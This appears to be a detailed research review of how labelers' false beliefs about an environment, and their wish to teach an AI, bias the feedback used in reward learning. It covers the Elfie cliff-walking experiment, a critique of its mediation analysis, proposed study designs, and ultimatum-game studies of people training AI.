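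The drawback is that labelers in RLHF usually see behavior carried out, as in the clips of simulated robots, and what they see may correct their mistakes. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that this always happens. A cautious person may steer the agent away from every edge and so never see that the edges are safe.

### Was the reward really the same for everyone?

The researchers gave both groups the same goal: Elfie had to reach the cookie and avoid the cliffs. They explained this in words and pictures before anyone read the second text. They wrote the second text to describe the ground without recommending a route, so they avoided commands such as "choose the longer path".

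Each text opened with a command, "Relax" in one and "BE CAREFUL!" in the other. The warning could make a fall seem worse as well as more likely, which is the same ambiguity as with the crash video in the previous section. This is probably a smaller problem here because participants did not watch an accident, but the experiment did not measure how bad they thought a fall would be.

### Turning routes into a score

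The researchers compared choices, corrections and interventions by the route each produced. They had calculated the best policy for each map on firm ground and on ground where Elfie slipped toward a hole with probability 1/3 on any square beside it. The rewards were the same as in the small grid. They chose maps on which the two best routes shared their first three steps and then separated widely.

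They measured the distance between routes with dynamic time warping, a method that pairs up the points of two paths in order. One point may be paired with several on the other path, so the paths can differ in length. The distance is the smallest total that any such pairing gives. The score for a game was

score = (distance from firm-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2

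with both distances averaged over the five rounds. The constant 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map.

On a map whose two best routes are 100 apart, a person who follows the firm-ground route exactly scores (0 + 125 − 100)/2 = 12.5, and a person who follows the slippery-ground route exactly scores (100 + 125 − 0)/2 = 112.5. A route equally far from both scores 62.5, whether it runs between them or wanders at random. Careless participants would therefore tend to pull both groups' scores toward 62.5 and make the effect of the text look smaller.

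Finally, the researchers standardized the scores, so that the effects are in standard deviations.

### What the texts changed

The table shows how people who read that the ground was stable differed from those who read that it was slippery. Negative numbers mean a lower rating of the risk along the cliff edge, or routes closer to the best ones for firm ground.

| Landscape | Perceived risk of slipping (95% interval) | Feedback, total effect (rough 95% interval) |
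|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.326 (−1.57 to −1.08) | −1.07 (−1.4 to −0.8) |
| Ice | −0.918 (−1.25 to −0.59) | −0.99 (−1.3 to −0.7) |

Shaheen and colleagues did not publish the total effects. They split each effect into one part that runs through perceived risk and one that does not, and the figures in the last column are the sums of those two parts. The intervals are approximate because calculating them from the published standard errors required some assumptions about how the estimates are related.

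An effect of one standard deviation is large. If the scores are roughly normal, there is about an 80% chance that a random person who read about slippery ground would have a more cautious score than a random person who read about stable ground. The figure for the safe-driving and crash videos was about 65%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that beliefs about the world matter more than beliefs about the agent. For example, the texts about the ground were much more explicit than the videos.

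The analysis also avoids the main statistical problem of the delivery game experiments. Each person contributed three scores, one per game, and the researchers used a model that allows scores from the same person to be similar.

The texts did not completely replace people's earlier beliefs. Among people who had read the same text, those who had seen more danger at the cliff edge in the first stage still tended to see more. The difference in perceived risk between the texts was also 0.41 standard deviations smaller on ice than on grass, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05, calculated from the published standard errors). People may accept a warning about grass more readily than a reassurance about ice.

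Every participant read one of the two texts, so the experiment can't show whether the warning made people more cautious, the reassurance made them less cautious, or both. A third group that read no text would have helped separate these effects and shown how people act on beliefs they form themselves, as labelers usually do. The random assignment of landscapes could provide some evidence about this, but the researchers analyzed grass and ice separately and did not report how much the pictures alone changed people's ratings or routes.

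Elfie never walked anywhere, so neither text was true or false, but this does not weaken the case against the matched-dynamics assumption. Whatever the ground was like, at least one group would have been wrong about it, and an algorithm that assumed both groups were right would have misread that group's routes.

### Is the effect the same in every game and landscape?

Shaheen and colleagues describe the effect of beliefs on feedback as consistent across the three games and "invariant" across the two landscapes. Their main evidence is the lack of statistically significant differences. For example, they tested whether the effect of the text, or the link between perceived risk and feedback, depended on the game. All p-values were at least 0.428 on grass and 0.120 on ice.

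A nonsignificant difference may mean the study was too small to detect one. Suppose the effect of the text was 0.3 standard deviations larger in one game than in another, and people's scores in the two games correlated at 0.5. With about 105 people in each landscape, a direct comparison of those two games would be significant less than half the time.

Showing that two effects are practically equal requires an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. For the games, the researchers published neither separate effects nor confidence intervals for the differences, but they have released their data, so others could calculate both.

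The researchers did publish an interval for the landscapes. They estimated the part of the effect that runs through perceived risk at −0.593 on grass and −0.327 on ice, a difference of −0.267 with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102. The interval includes zero, but it also includes differences almost twice as large as the estimate for ice. The result would have failed an equivalence test with limits of ±0.2.

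The total effects on feedback are much closer, at −1.07 and −0.99, but a rough interval for the difference between them extends to about half a standard deviation in one direction and a third in the other.

There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that the text affected feedback in all three games and both landscapes. The average effect across the games was about one standard deviation. If the text had no effect in one game, its effect in the other two would have to average about 1.5 standard deviations, and the tests would almost certainly have detected a difference that large between games. This is enough to support the researchers' practical conclusion that a developer cannot avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

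The agreement between these games is not very surprising, however, because all three asked people to decide between much the same two kinds of route, and the researchers scored them with the same formula. Labelers' beliefs might affect other kinds of feedback differently, such as numerical ratings or written comments. Even in the off-switch game, people edited a plan, whereas a real off switch ends the task.

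On ice, people's routes became less cautious as they played, with scores 0.17 standard deviations lower in the third game than in the first. They can't have learned this from Elfie's success, because they never saw her walk. They may have become tired or begun to forget the text. Random ordering spreads this drift evenly over the three games, but a labeler who works all day has more time to forget an instruction than someone in a 25-minute experiment.

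### A small world and a large shock

The researchers acknowledge that a grid is simpler than most places where a robot has to work. In traffic, for instance, the consequences of an action are much less obvious. Labelers may hold more false beliefs about traffic, but a few lines of text may also do less to change them.

The researchers also describe their manipulation as drastic, since one group read that the edges were completely safe and the other that the ground sloped toward the cliffs. Real misconceptions are often subtler, but they may still be harmful. In the small grid from the first section, the detour becomes the better route once the chance of a fall exceeds about 1.9%, and the researchers used a probability about 18 times that to calculate the slippery-ground routes. A labeler who weighed risks carefully would therefore change routes over a much smaller error. Testing whether people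 do this would require several texts with intermediate risks, such as 1%, 3% and 10%.

Another limitation they raise is that keeping away from every hole on a crowded map may take more thought than walking straight across it. If people who found this hard drew poor routes, their scores would move toward the middle and the experiment would understate the effect. If they instead followed the edge of the map, which is easy to plan and close to many of the cautious routes, the experiment would overstate it.

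### Can an algorithm infer beliefs and rewards together?

If feedback depends on both beliefs and rewards, an obvious response is to have the algorithm estimate both. The difficulty is that there are usually far more unknowns than the data can determine. By Rawat and Rust's count, a person's complete behavior in a world with S states and A actions provides S(A − 1) independent numbers. The unknowns number

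1 + S(A − 1) + S²A

where the first term is the discount factor, the second the rewards and the third the beliefs about where each action leads. Elfie's maps have 72 squares and four moves, so behavior provides 216 numbers and there are 20,953 unknowns. Researchers have to make up the difference with assumptions, such as that ice is equally slippery everywhere.

Gong and Zhang make such assumptions in their algorithm. They suppose that the labeler works out an ideal plan for the robot from her rewards and beliefs. Her rating is the maximum rating times the geometric mean of the probabilities that this plan gives to the robot's actions. If the robot takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6, so on a scale with a maximum of 5 she gives it a 3. The algorithm starts with a rough guess about her rewards and beliefs and adjusts both until the predicted ratings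 fit the real ones.

The researchers tested their algorithm on simulated people who wrongly believed, for example, that a robot's "up" command moved it down. The distance between the inferred and true rewards was 12.2 for their algorithm, compared with 23.3 and 26.7 for two methods that assumed correct beliefs. Those two methods learned the opposite of the true preferences. When applied to the ratings of the coffee robots, the algorithm inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet, which matched what they had said. A version that ignored false beliefs inferred the reverse. This result is encouraging, but it comes from 12 people per robot and was checked against only a single survey question.

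Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior cannot be split uniquely into what someone wants and how they plan. Gong and Zhang reply that the proof doesn't rule out this approach, because it applies when the process that turns rewards and beliefs into feedback is unknown. They assume a formula for that process, so not every possible reward fits the same ratings. They concede that several combinations of reward and belief may still fit equally well.

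The reply is correct, but it depends heavily on the formula, and nobody has shown that people rate robots by a geometric mean. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes later theoretical work showing that an algorithm with a wrong model of behavior almost always infers a wrong reward. The experiment with Elfie does not help choose the formula either. It shows that a model of labelers should include their beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward model on their data or test whether any algorithm could recover the beliefs they had induced.

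Including beliefs can also introduce a new mistake. Suppose a labeler knows that the ground is firm but dislikes seeing the robot near an edge. Her routes alone would look the same as those of someone who believed the ground was slippery, so an algorithm that looks for false beliefs may wrongly conclude that she overestimates the danger and send the robot along the edge.

### Using tasks with a known goal

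A safer approach is to learn what people believe from a task where their goal is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about how each type of serve affected their chances of winning. This was possible because the researchers could reasonably assume that every server wanted to win the game.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this idea to help people control machines. Their algorithm first uses a person's actions in tasks with known rewards to estimate the dynamics that would make those actions sensible. It then uses these dynamics to infer what the person wants in new tasks. In simulations, a standard reward-learning method recovered accurate rewards with the estimated dynamics but failed when it assumed that people knew the real ones. The researchers also tested the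 first step with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, and the estimated dynamics explained the players' actions better than the real dynamics did.

The known tasks have to vary, because if a person always heads for the same target, an algorithm can fit anything she does with a model in which she believes every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different rewards. They note that their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that learning the right dynamics then usually becomes too difficult. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) provides some theoretical support for varying the rewards. If the rewards can depend on where each action leads, optimal actions are enough to identify almost any dynamics in which every state has some chance of following every other. Real labelers don't always act optimally, so their actions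 would provide less information.

An RLHF developer could have labelers play a short game like Elfie's, with a stated goal, before they start labeling. The game would have to involve the same dynamics as the real task, because a labeler's beliefs about ice are weak evidence of their beliefs about traffic.

### Choosing which clips to compare

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* models a labeler whose expectations about the future may be wrong. Its algorithm estimates the reward inside a segment separately from the reward she expects afterward. The paper simulates two people who want a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believes the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two make different choices, but the algorithm recovers the same reward from both.

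This took about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the grid had only 25 squares. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended on the same square, because the labeler then expects the same future for both, and that expectation cancels out of the comparison.

The method would not have worked for Elfie's plans. Both routes ended at the cookie, so expectations about what came afterward should have canceled out, yet the texts still changed people's feedback. Participants were judging plans, so their beliefs about what might happen along the way still mattered. In a recorded clip, the labeler can see whether the robot fell. But if people judge decisions by their risk, as the regret model supposes, someone who thinks the ground is slippery may still give worse feedback to a robot that crossed it safely.

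### Telling labelers, and asking them

Gong and Zhang mention that the simplest response to a false belief is to tell people about it and hope this works. The experiment with Elfie gives some reason for that hope, because a few lines of text produced a large difference in both perceived risk and feedback. A developer who knows the dynamics could give labelers an accurate description with actual probabilities. But an error in the labeling instructions could also affect the feedback of everyone who reads them.

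Developers could also ask labelers what they expect to happen and store the answers with the labels. If a labeler rejects the short route and rates a slip as likely, someone can check whether she is right before an algorithm learns to avoid short routes. But asking takes time, and people may choose differently once they have thought about the risk. Everyone in the experiment rated the risk shortly before the games, so the experiment can't show how much being asked affected their choices.

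## Can mediation analysis show that a belief caused the change in feedback?

The two texts about the ground changed both how dangerous participants thought the cliff edge was and which routes they preferred. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the change in beliefs helped cause the change in preferences. Random assignment alone can't establish this, because a text could change beliefs and preferences separately. The researchers therefore used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect occurs through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here the mediator is the participant's belief about the ground, measured by a rating of how likely Elfie was to slip.

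### Four numbers

The method fits two regressions to the data:

- risk rating = constant + a × text + error
- feedback = constant + b × risk rating + c′ × text + error

The text is coded as 1 if it described stable ground and 0 if it described slippery ground. Path a is the effect of the text on the rating of perceived risk. Path b is how much more cautious the feedback is for each extra standard deviation of perceived risk, among people who read the same text. The direct effect, c′, is the difference in feedback between the two texts among people who gave the same rating. The indirect effect, a × b, is the part of the text's effect on feedback that appears to run through the belief. Both regressions adjusted for the ratings and routes participants gave before reading the text.

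On grass, the stable text lowered the risk rating by 1.326 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with feedback that was 0.448 standard deviations more cautious. The change in belief should therefore have made feedback less cautious by 1.326 × 0.448, or about 0.59 standard deviations.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Text to risk rating (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
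| Risk rating to feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b), 95% interval | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| Indirect effect as a share of the total | 56% | 33% |

A manipulation check, like the one in the driving study, tests only path a. Mediation analysis also estimates path b, and nearly all the difficulties concern path b.

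### An interval for a product

The product of two uncertain estimates usually has a lopsided distribution, so the standard symmetrical interval fits it poorly. Shaheen and colleagues therefore simulated the distribution. For grass, they drew a random value of a from a bell curve centered on −1.326, with a spread equal to the standard error of 0.123, and a random value of b from a bell curve centered on 0.448, with a spread of 0.111. They then multiplied the two values. For example, draws of −1.40 and 0.50 would give −0.70. The middle 95% of 20,000 such products ran from −0.920 to −0.292.

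If the total effect is held at its estimate, this interval corresponds to a mediated share of 27% to 86% on grass. On ice the range is 15% to 55%. The shares are very imprecise even if every assumption holds. The simulation also accounts only for sampling error. If something other than belief inflates b, all 20,000 draws come from a distribution centered on the wrong value.

### Nobody randomized the beliefs

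The experiment randomized which text people read, but not how dangerous they thought the edge was afterwards. Two people who read the same text may rate the danger differently because one is naturally more cautious, and that person may also draw safer routes regardless of what she believes about the ground.

In an invented example, half of the participants are bold and half are cautious. Being cautious adds 2 points to a participant's risk rating and 20 points to the caution of their feedback, and so does reading the slippery text. The belief itself has no effect on feedback.

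| Text | Temperament | Risk rating | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Bold | 1 | 20 |
| Stable | Cautious | 3 | 40 |
| Slippery | Bold | 3 | 40 |
| Slippery | Cautious | 5 | 60 |

The stable text lowers the average rating by 2 and the average feedback score by 20. Among people who read the same text, each additional rating point goes with 10 more points of feedback, so the estimated indirect effect is a × b = −2 × 10 = −20. The estimated direct effect is zero, because everyone who gave a rating of 3 has a feedback score of 40. An analyst would conclude that belief caused the entire drop in feedback, although it caused none of it.

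The error arises from comparing people with the same rating. Someone who rates the risk at 3 after reading that the ground is stable is probably cautious, while someone who does so after reading that it is slippery is probably bold. This comparison is meant to hold belief constant, but it also pairs cautious readers of one text with bold readers of the other, which hides the direct effect. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, illustrates the problem with the example of students whose love of math affects both how long they study and how well they do. He thinks the problem probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses.

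Shaheen and colleagues' baselines reduce this problem. A cautious person would probably have drawn cautious routes before reading the text, and the regressions adjust for those early routes. The early routes did not significantly predict the later risk ratings (p = 0.431 on grass and 0.115 on ice), as they should have if temperament strongly affected both. But the baselines are short and noisy, so they can remove only part of the influence of temperament.

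### The assumption in symbols

Statisticians call the missing condition sequential ignorability. Let X be the text, M the belief and C the baselines. M(x) is the belief a person would hold after reading text x, and Y(x, m) is the feedback she would give if she had read text x and held belief m. For a reader of the slippery text, the indirect effect is

Y(slippery, M(stable)) − Y(slippery, M(slippery))

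The first term is the feedback she would give if she had read that the ground was slippery but held the belief that the other text would have given her. Nobody can observe this for any participant. To estimate its average, researchers assume, for all texts x and x′ and every belief m, that

- {Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C
- Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "among people with the same". The first line says that the text a person reads is unrelated to how she would respond to either text, which random assignment guarantees. The second says that among people with the same text and baselines, beliefs are as good as random. Nothing in the experiment guarantees that, and no test on the data can confirm it.

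Imai, Keele and Yamamoto proved in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) that researchers can recover the average indirect effect if both lines hold. To calculate it by multiplying a and b, they also need the relationships to be linear and belief to have the same effect under both texts, as Imai, Keele and Tingley explain in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (2010). Shaheen and colleagues did not report testing whether belief had the same effect under both texts, though their published data would allow such a test.

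Baselines also can't correct for confounding that the text itself creates. The words "BE CAREFUL!" may make a fall seem worse to some readers than to others. If the more alarmed readers give higher risk ratings and also draw safer routes, their alarm inflates b. Adding a measure of alarm to the regression would not solve this, because the analysis can adjust only for things the text could not have changed.

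### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Suppose the true b is 0.20 and temperament or something similar accounts for the rest of the estimate. The total effects stay the same, because they come from random assignment, but they divide differently:

- On grass, the indirect effect shrinks from −0.593 to −1.326 × 0.20 = −0.265, or 25% of the total.
- On ice, it shrinks from −0.327 to −0.918 × 0.20 = −0.184, or 19% of the total.

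A sensitivity analysis shows how much hidden influence would be needed to produce such a change. Imai, Keele and Tingley measure this influence by ρ, the correlation between the error terms of the two regressions. It is zero under sequential ignorability and positive if a hidden trait raises both perceived risk and cautious feedback. The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals the correlation between mediator and outcome among people with the same treatment and baselines.

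Their own example is a trial with 1,801 unemployed workers, some of whom attended job-search workshops. The workshops seemed to reduce depression slightly by raising confidence, but this indirect effect vanished at a ρ of −0.165 or −0.245, depending on which group they calculated it for. The sign is negative because higher confidence goes with less depression. In another study, the indirect effect vanished only at a ρ of 0.48.

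Shaheen and colleagues did not report a sensitivity analysis, but their test statistics allow a rough one. In both landscapes, the indirect effect would vanish at a ρ of about 0.4. It would lose statistical significance at a ρ slightly above 0.2, which would also reduce b to roughly 0.20. A trait produces a ρ of 0.2 if it explains 20% of the remaining variation in each of perceived risk and feedback, and it would have to explain about 40% of each to remove the indirect effect. Temperament probably doesn't explain 40% once the analysis has adjusted for earlier ratings and routes, but 20% is plausible, especially if several traits act together.

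One number for ρ assumes that the hidden influence is equally strong at every level of belief. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, drop this requirement and limit the error in average feedback at each level of belief to

√(v × (γ − 1))

Here v is the variance in feedback due to the hidden trait, and γ is the largest factor by which knowing someone's belief can multiply the probability of any level of the trait. Suppose half of each text's readers are cautious, and at most 75% of the readers who give any particular rating are cautious, so γ = 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. If cautious people's feedback is 0.6 standard deviations higher than bold people's, v is 0.09 and the limit is √(0.09 × 0.5) = 0.21. The error can occur under both texts, so the indirect effect could be off by as much as 0.42, which is more than the estimate for ice but less than the one for grass.

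### A rating taken straight after the text

Factors other than temperament could also explain the result. The researchers measured belief with a single rating, just after participants had read whether Elfie could slip if her plan took her past an edge, which nearly gave away the answer.

A participant can answer correctly by repeating what she has just read, whether or not she believes it, so the large value of a is weaker evidence that beliefs changed. This can also inflate b, because attentive or obliging participants will tend to follow the text in both the rating and the games, while others will follow it in neither. Attentive people would then give higher ratings and more cautious feedback than inattentive people after the slippery text, and lower ratings and less cautious feedback after the stable text. Ratings and feedback would therefore be positively correlated within each group,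 even if belief had no effect on feedback. Adjusting for baseline caution would not remove this correlation, because attention makes people more cautious after one text and less cautious after the other.

Random error in the rating has the opposite effect, because it usually pulls b toward zero. For example, someone who believes there is a modest risk may tick 3 or 4 almost arbitrarily. If only 60% of the variation in ratings among people who read the same text reflected real differences in belief, the corrected b on grass would be 0.448/0.6 = 0.75, and the indirect effect would be −0.99, or 93% of the total. On ice, the same correction would raise the indirect effect's share of the total from 33% to 55%.

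The true share on grass could therefore be well below 56% or close to 100%, and the data don't show which. Collecting several ratings on different maps, or asking for the risk as a percentage, would reduce the noise. Asking people to predict how many of ten walks would end in a fall would at least make it harder for them to answer by repeating the text.

### What is left over

The direct effect was statistically significant in both landscapes, and Shaheen and colleagues take this as evidence of other pathways that the rating did not capture. As the last calculation shows, some of the direct effect may actually come through belief, because the rating measured belief poorly.

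Several other pathways could produce the same direct effect, c′, and they would matter to developers in different ways. The text may have changed beliefs that the question did not cover, such as whether a slip would carry Elfie toward the hole or away from it. In that case, the direct effect also comes from beliefs about the dynamics, which strengthens the researchers' conclusion. The warning may also have made a fall seem worse, which is a change in what people want. Or participants may have drawn the routes they thought the experimenter wanted.

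Participants gave the rating before they played the games, so they cannot have inferred their beliefs from the routes they chose.

### Randomizing the belief as well

Psychologists have long known about these problems. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* reports that statisticians have criticized the method for decades, yet almost every issue of a leading journal in social or personality psychology includes it. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) recommends experiments over purely statistical mediation analysis, but warns that some threats to valid inference remain even in experiments.

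Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that when an experiment randomizes only the treatment, and the mediator and outcome each have two possible values, the range of indirect effects consistent with the data always includes zero. Without further assumptions, researchers therefore can't tell whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

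Even if one experiment shows that the text changes beliefs and another shows that beliefs change feedback, the text may not change feedback by changing beliefs. Suppose half of all labelers believe whatever they read but ignore risk when they choose routes, and the other half ignore the text but choose routes according to their own beliefs. On average, the text changes beliefs and beliefs change feedback, yet the text does not change anyone's feedback by changing their beliefs.

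Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose designs that combine the two steps more carefully. In a parallel design, researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two experiments. One randomizes only the treatment, while the other randomizes both the treatment and the mediator. To calculate the indirect effect, researchers must assume that setting the mediator has no side effects and that the mediator's effect on each individual is the same under both treatments.

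In a crossover design, each person takes part twice. A labeler might first see an icy landscape, state the risk of slipping and choose routes. She would then see a grassy landscape with a note giving the risk she had stated, and choose again. Any change in her routes would be a direct effect of the landscape, provided the first round did not influence the second. That assumption is doubtful if she remembers her earlier routes, though a gap of some weeks would help. In a study of attitudes to immigration that Imai and colleagues discuss, there was little carry-over after about two weeks.

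Beliefs are harder to set than most mediators because people may not accept what they read. Both designs have versions in which the experimenter only nudges the mediator, but these give an answer only for people whose beliefs respond to the nudge. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis* proposes another approach, which Simonsohn describes as using several treatments that should change the mediator by different amounts. For Elfie, texts that differ only in the stated risk of slipping would also work here. If feedback changed in proportion to belief, alarm at the words "BE CAREFUL!" could not explain the pattern.

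### A design for labelers

The best template for a labeler study comes from political science. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 4,500 people on Prolific about invented candidates for mayor. They wanted to measure how much of the effect of a candidate's race on votes arises because voters infer the candidate's party from it. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw the candidates' party and voted, a second guessed the party but did not vote, and a third voted without seeing the party. No one had to state a belief just before making a choice, which removes one weakness of the Elfie experiment.

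A candidate's race had its effect mainly through participants' guesses about the candidate's party. They guessed that 70% of the Black candidates were Democrats, compared with 30% of the white ones. Political experience had only a very small indirect effect through guesses about party, even though its overall effect changed when participants could see the party. So if a warning has a smaller effect when labelers are told the true risk, this doesn't prove that the warning had worked by changing their beliefs about risk.

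For labelers, the landscape could take the place of race, and the risk of slipping the place of party. A picture of ice suggests danger without stating it, so the experimenter can combine it with any risk, for instance by mentioning spiked boots. The three groups would be:

- Stated risk: participants see ice or grass, read that Elfie slips either almost never or one time in three, and choose between routes.
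- Belief only: participants see ice or grass and say which of the two risks is closer to the truth, but choose no routes.
- Choice only: participants see ice or grass and choose between routes.

Suppose that in the belief-only group, 80% of those who see ice think the edge is risky, compared with 30% of those who see grass. In the stated-risk group, people who see ice choose the detour 80% of the time if they read that the edge is risky and 30% if they read that it is safe. For grass, the figures are 70% and 20%. The expected shares of detours are then

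- ice, with beliefs typical of ice: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70%
- ice, with beliefs typical of grass: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45%
- grass, with beliefs typical of grass: 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35%

Belief accounts for 25 percentage points (70 − 45) of the total effect of 35, and the other 10 (45 − 35) do not depend on it. The choice-only group provides a check on the assumptions. If they hold, about 70% of its members who see ice and 35% of those who see grass should choose the detour. Figures of 90% and 35% would mean that at least one assumption had failed.

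One of those assumptions is that people respond to a risk they read about in the same way as to one they infer. Another is that people who associate ice with danger respond to the stated risks in the same way as other people with similar backgrounds. If they also fear falls more, the estimate will still be biased. Aklin and colleagues recommend collecting plenty of background information to make this bias less likely, and they use any mismatch with the choice-only group to estimate how far off the results might be. The design also needs many more people than the 211 who planned Elfie's walks, because it divides participants among three groups and several combinations of landscape and risk.

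### If the mediation analysis fails

Even if b were entirely spurious, the randomized effects of the texts on ratings and feedback would remain, because neither depends on sequential ignorability.

Those effects are enough to support part of the warning to developers. If the warning changed how much people minded a fall, some of the difference in feedback would reflect a real difference in rewards. But it is hard to believe that none of the difference came from people thinking Elfie might slip. That judgment rests more on common sense and the design of the experiment than on the mediation analysis, and it doesn't support a figure such as 56%.

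The mechanism matters more for choosing a remedy. Gong and Zhang's algorithm, which infers beliefs and rewards together, would help if the text changed the feedback by changing what participants believed about the ground, but not if the text alarmed them or they were just trying to please the experimenters.

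## Do people act differently when told they are training an AI, or are they pleasing the experimenter?

Reward-learning algorithms treat a label as a report of what the labeler prefers, but she may choose it to teach the AI how to behave. Someone who likes blunt answers might still choose the gentler of two, because she thinks a chatbot with millions of users ought to be gentle. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) found that participants behaved differently when they were told that an AI would learn from them. But telling people this also gives them a hint about the purpose of the study, so they may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted.

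### Splitting ten dollars

The experiments used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than 30% of the total. One prominent theory is that they do so because unfair offers make them angry.

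In the first experiment, 213 people from Prolific played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed those up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 randomly chosen participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, these participants also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group of 103 saw neither the picture nor any mention of training.

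People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group, but not more of the fair ones. A second experiment added a group who would train an AI that only other participants would encounter. Treiman and colleagues show acceptance rates in graphs and give test statistics in the text. The table gives approximate values of Cohen's d for the rejection of unfair offers, calculated from these statistics.

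| Experiment | Comparison | People per group | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training for self, control | 110, 103 | 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
| 2 | Training for self, control | 127, 101 | 0.62 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| 2 | Training for others, control | 107, 101 | 0.69 | 0.41 to 0.97 |

The researchers preregistered both experiments and used each person, rather than each decision, as the unit of analysis, so a shift in behavior is well established.

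In the first experiment, participants may have rejected unfair offers to earn more later. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly drawn round, and the rate would rise to 15% in the later session, when teaching the AI to offer $5 instead of $2 would be worth 45 cents. The second experiment makes this explanation unlikely, because people who trained an AI for others rejected about as many unfair offers as people who trained one for themselves. The difference between those two groups was about 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so self-interest may still have some effect.

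Rejecting offers cost people very little. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers lost, on average, 5 of the 17.5 cents she would have earned by accepting everything. The fixed payment for the six-minute task was about 85 cents.

### Lesson, habit or reflex?

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants showed the same shift in behavior whether or not they could benefit from the AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool concluded that people change their behavior to instill desired routines in the AI.

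Some of the results fit that conclusion poorly. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the researchers also told some participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI after its training, and the results were remarkably similar. Those participants had little reason to teach the AI, although they may have supposed that someone outside the study would use it.

The researchers also invited participants back to play again, this time telling them that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than the others. Someone who rejected offers only to teach the AI would have had no reason to continue. Treiman and colleagues attribute this behavior to habit, but it would also appear if the first session had changed people's idea of a fair offer, if they wanted to be consistent, or if they still held the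 same guess about what the researchers hoped to see.

The researchers had not asked participants about their motives. Kool suggests in WashU's article about the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that the setting may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the consequences.

The group's next paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), examined how much people deliberate. In its three experiments, an AI would learn from participants how to respond to proposals, which either they or other people would make in a later session. A selfish participant who would be making those proposals herself should accept every offer, because she would earn more now and later face an AI that accepts whatever she offers. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers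 concluded that they were relying on intuition. The rejections are evidence against greed as a motive, but not against a desire to teach the AI, since someone who wants AI systems to reject unfair offers would also reject them.

The evidence of deliberate behavior is better in settings where people have something to gain. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), participants who faced personalized prices answered ten survey questions about risk. On seven of them, their answers differed, by at least one of three statistical tests, from those of the people whose answers had trained the pricing algorithm. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), almost half of the participants, who used a music recommender, said they definitely adapt their behavior in daily life to shape what such systems show them.

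An experiment could test whether participants are trying to teach the AI by varying how much each person's choices influence it. Half the participants would read that the AI will learn from 10 people, and the other half that it will learn from 10,000. Someone who rejects a $2 offer in order to teach the AI would have much less reason to do so in the second group, while someone's anger or habit would be just as strong a reason in either group.

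### How a lesson misleads an algorithm

Suppose that in ordinary play, when a proposer offers people a share of $10, they accept 75% of $3 offers and 95% of $5 offers. An AI proposer that maximizes its own earnings will offer $3, because that earns it 7 × 0.75 = $5.25 on average, while offering $5 earns it 5 × 0.95 = $4.75. If people accept only 60% of $3 offers while they are training the AI, offering $3 earns it 7 × 0.60 = $4.20, so it learns to offer $5. People have taught the AI to offer more, but it now underestimates how often they accept $3 when they are not teaching.

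Labelers who try to teach the chatbot can also exaggerate their preferences. Suppose they would choose the shorter answer 55% of the time if they reported what they preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a reward gap of 0.2. If they think the chatbot has become far too wordy and choose the shorter answer 80% of the time to teach it to be briefer, the implied gap is 1.39, about seven times as large. A chatbot trained on that reward may shorten its answers more than any of them wanted.

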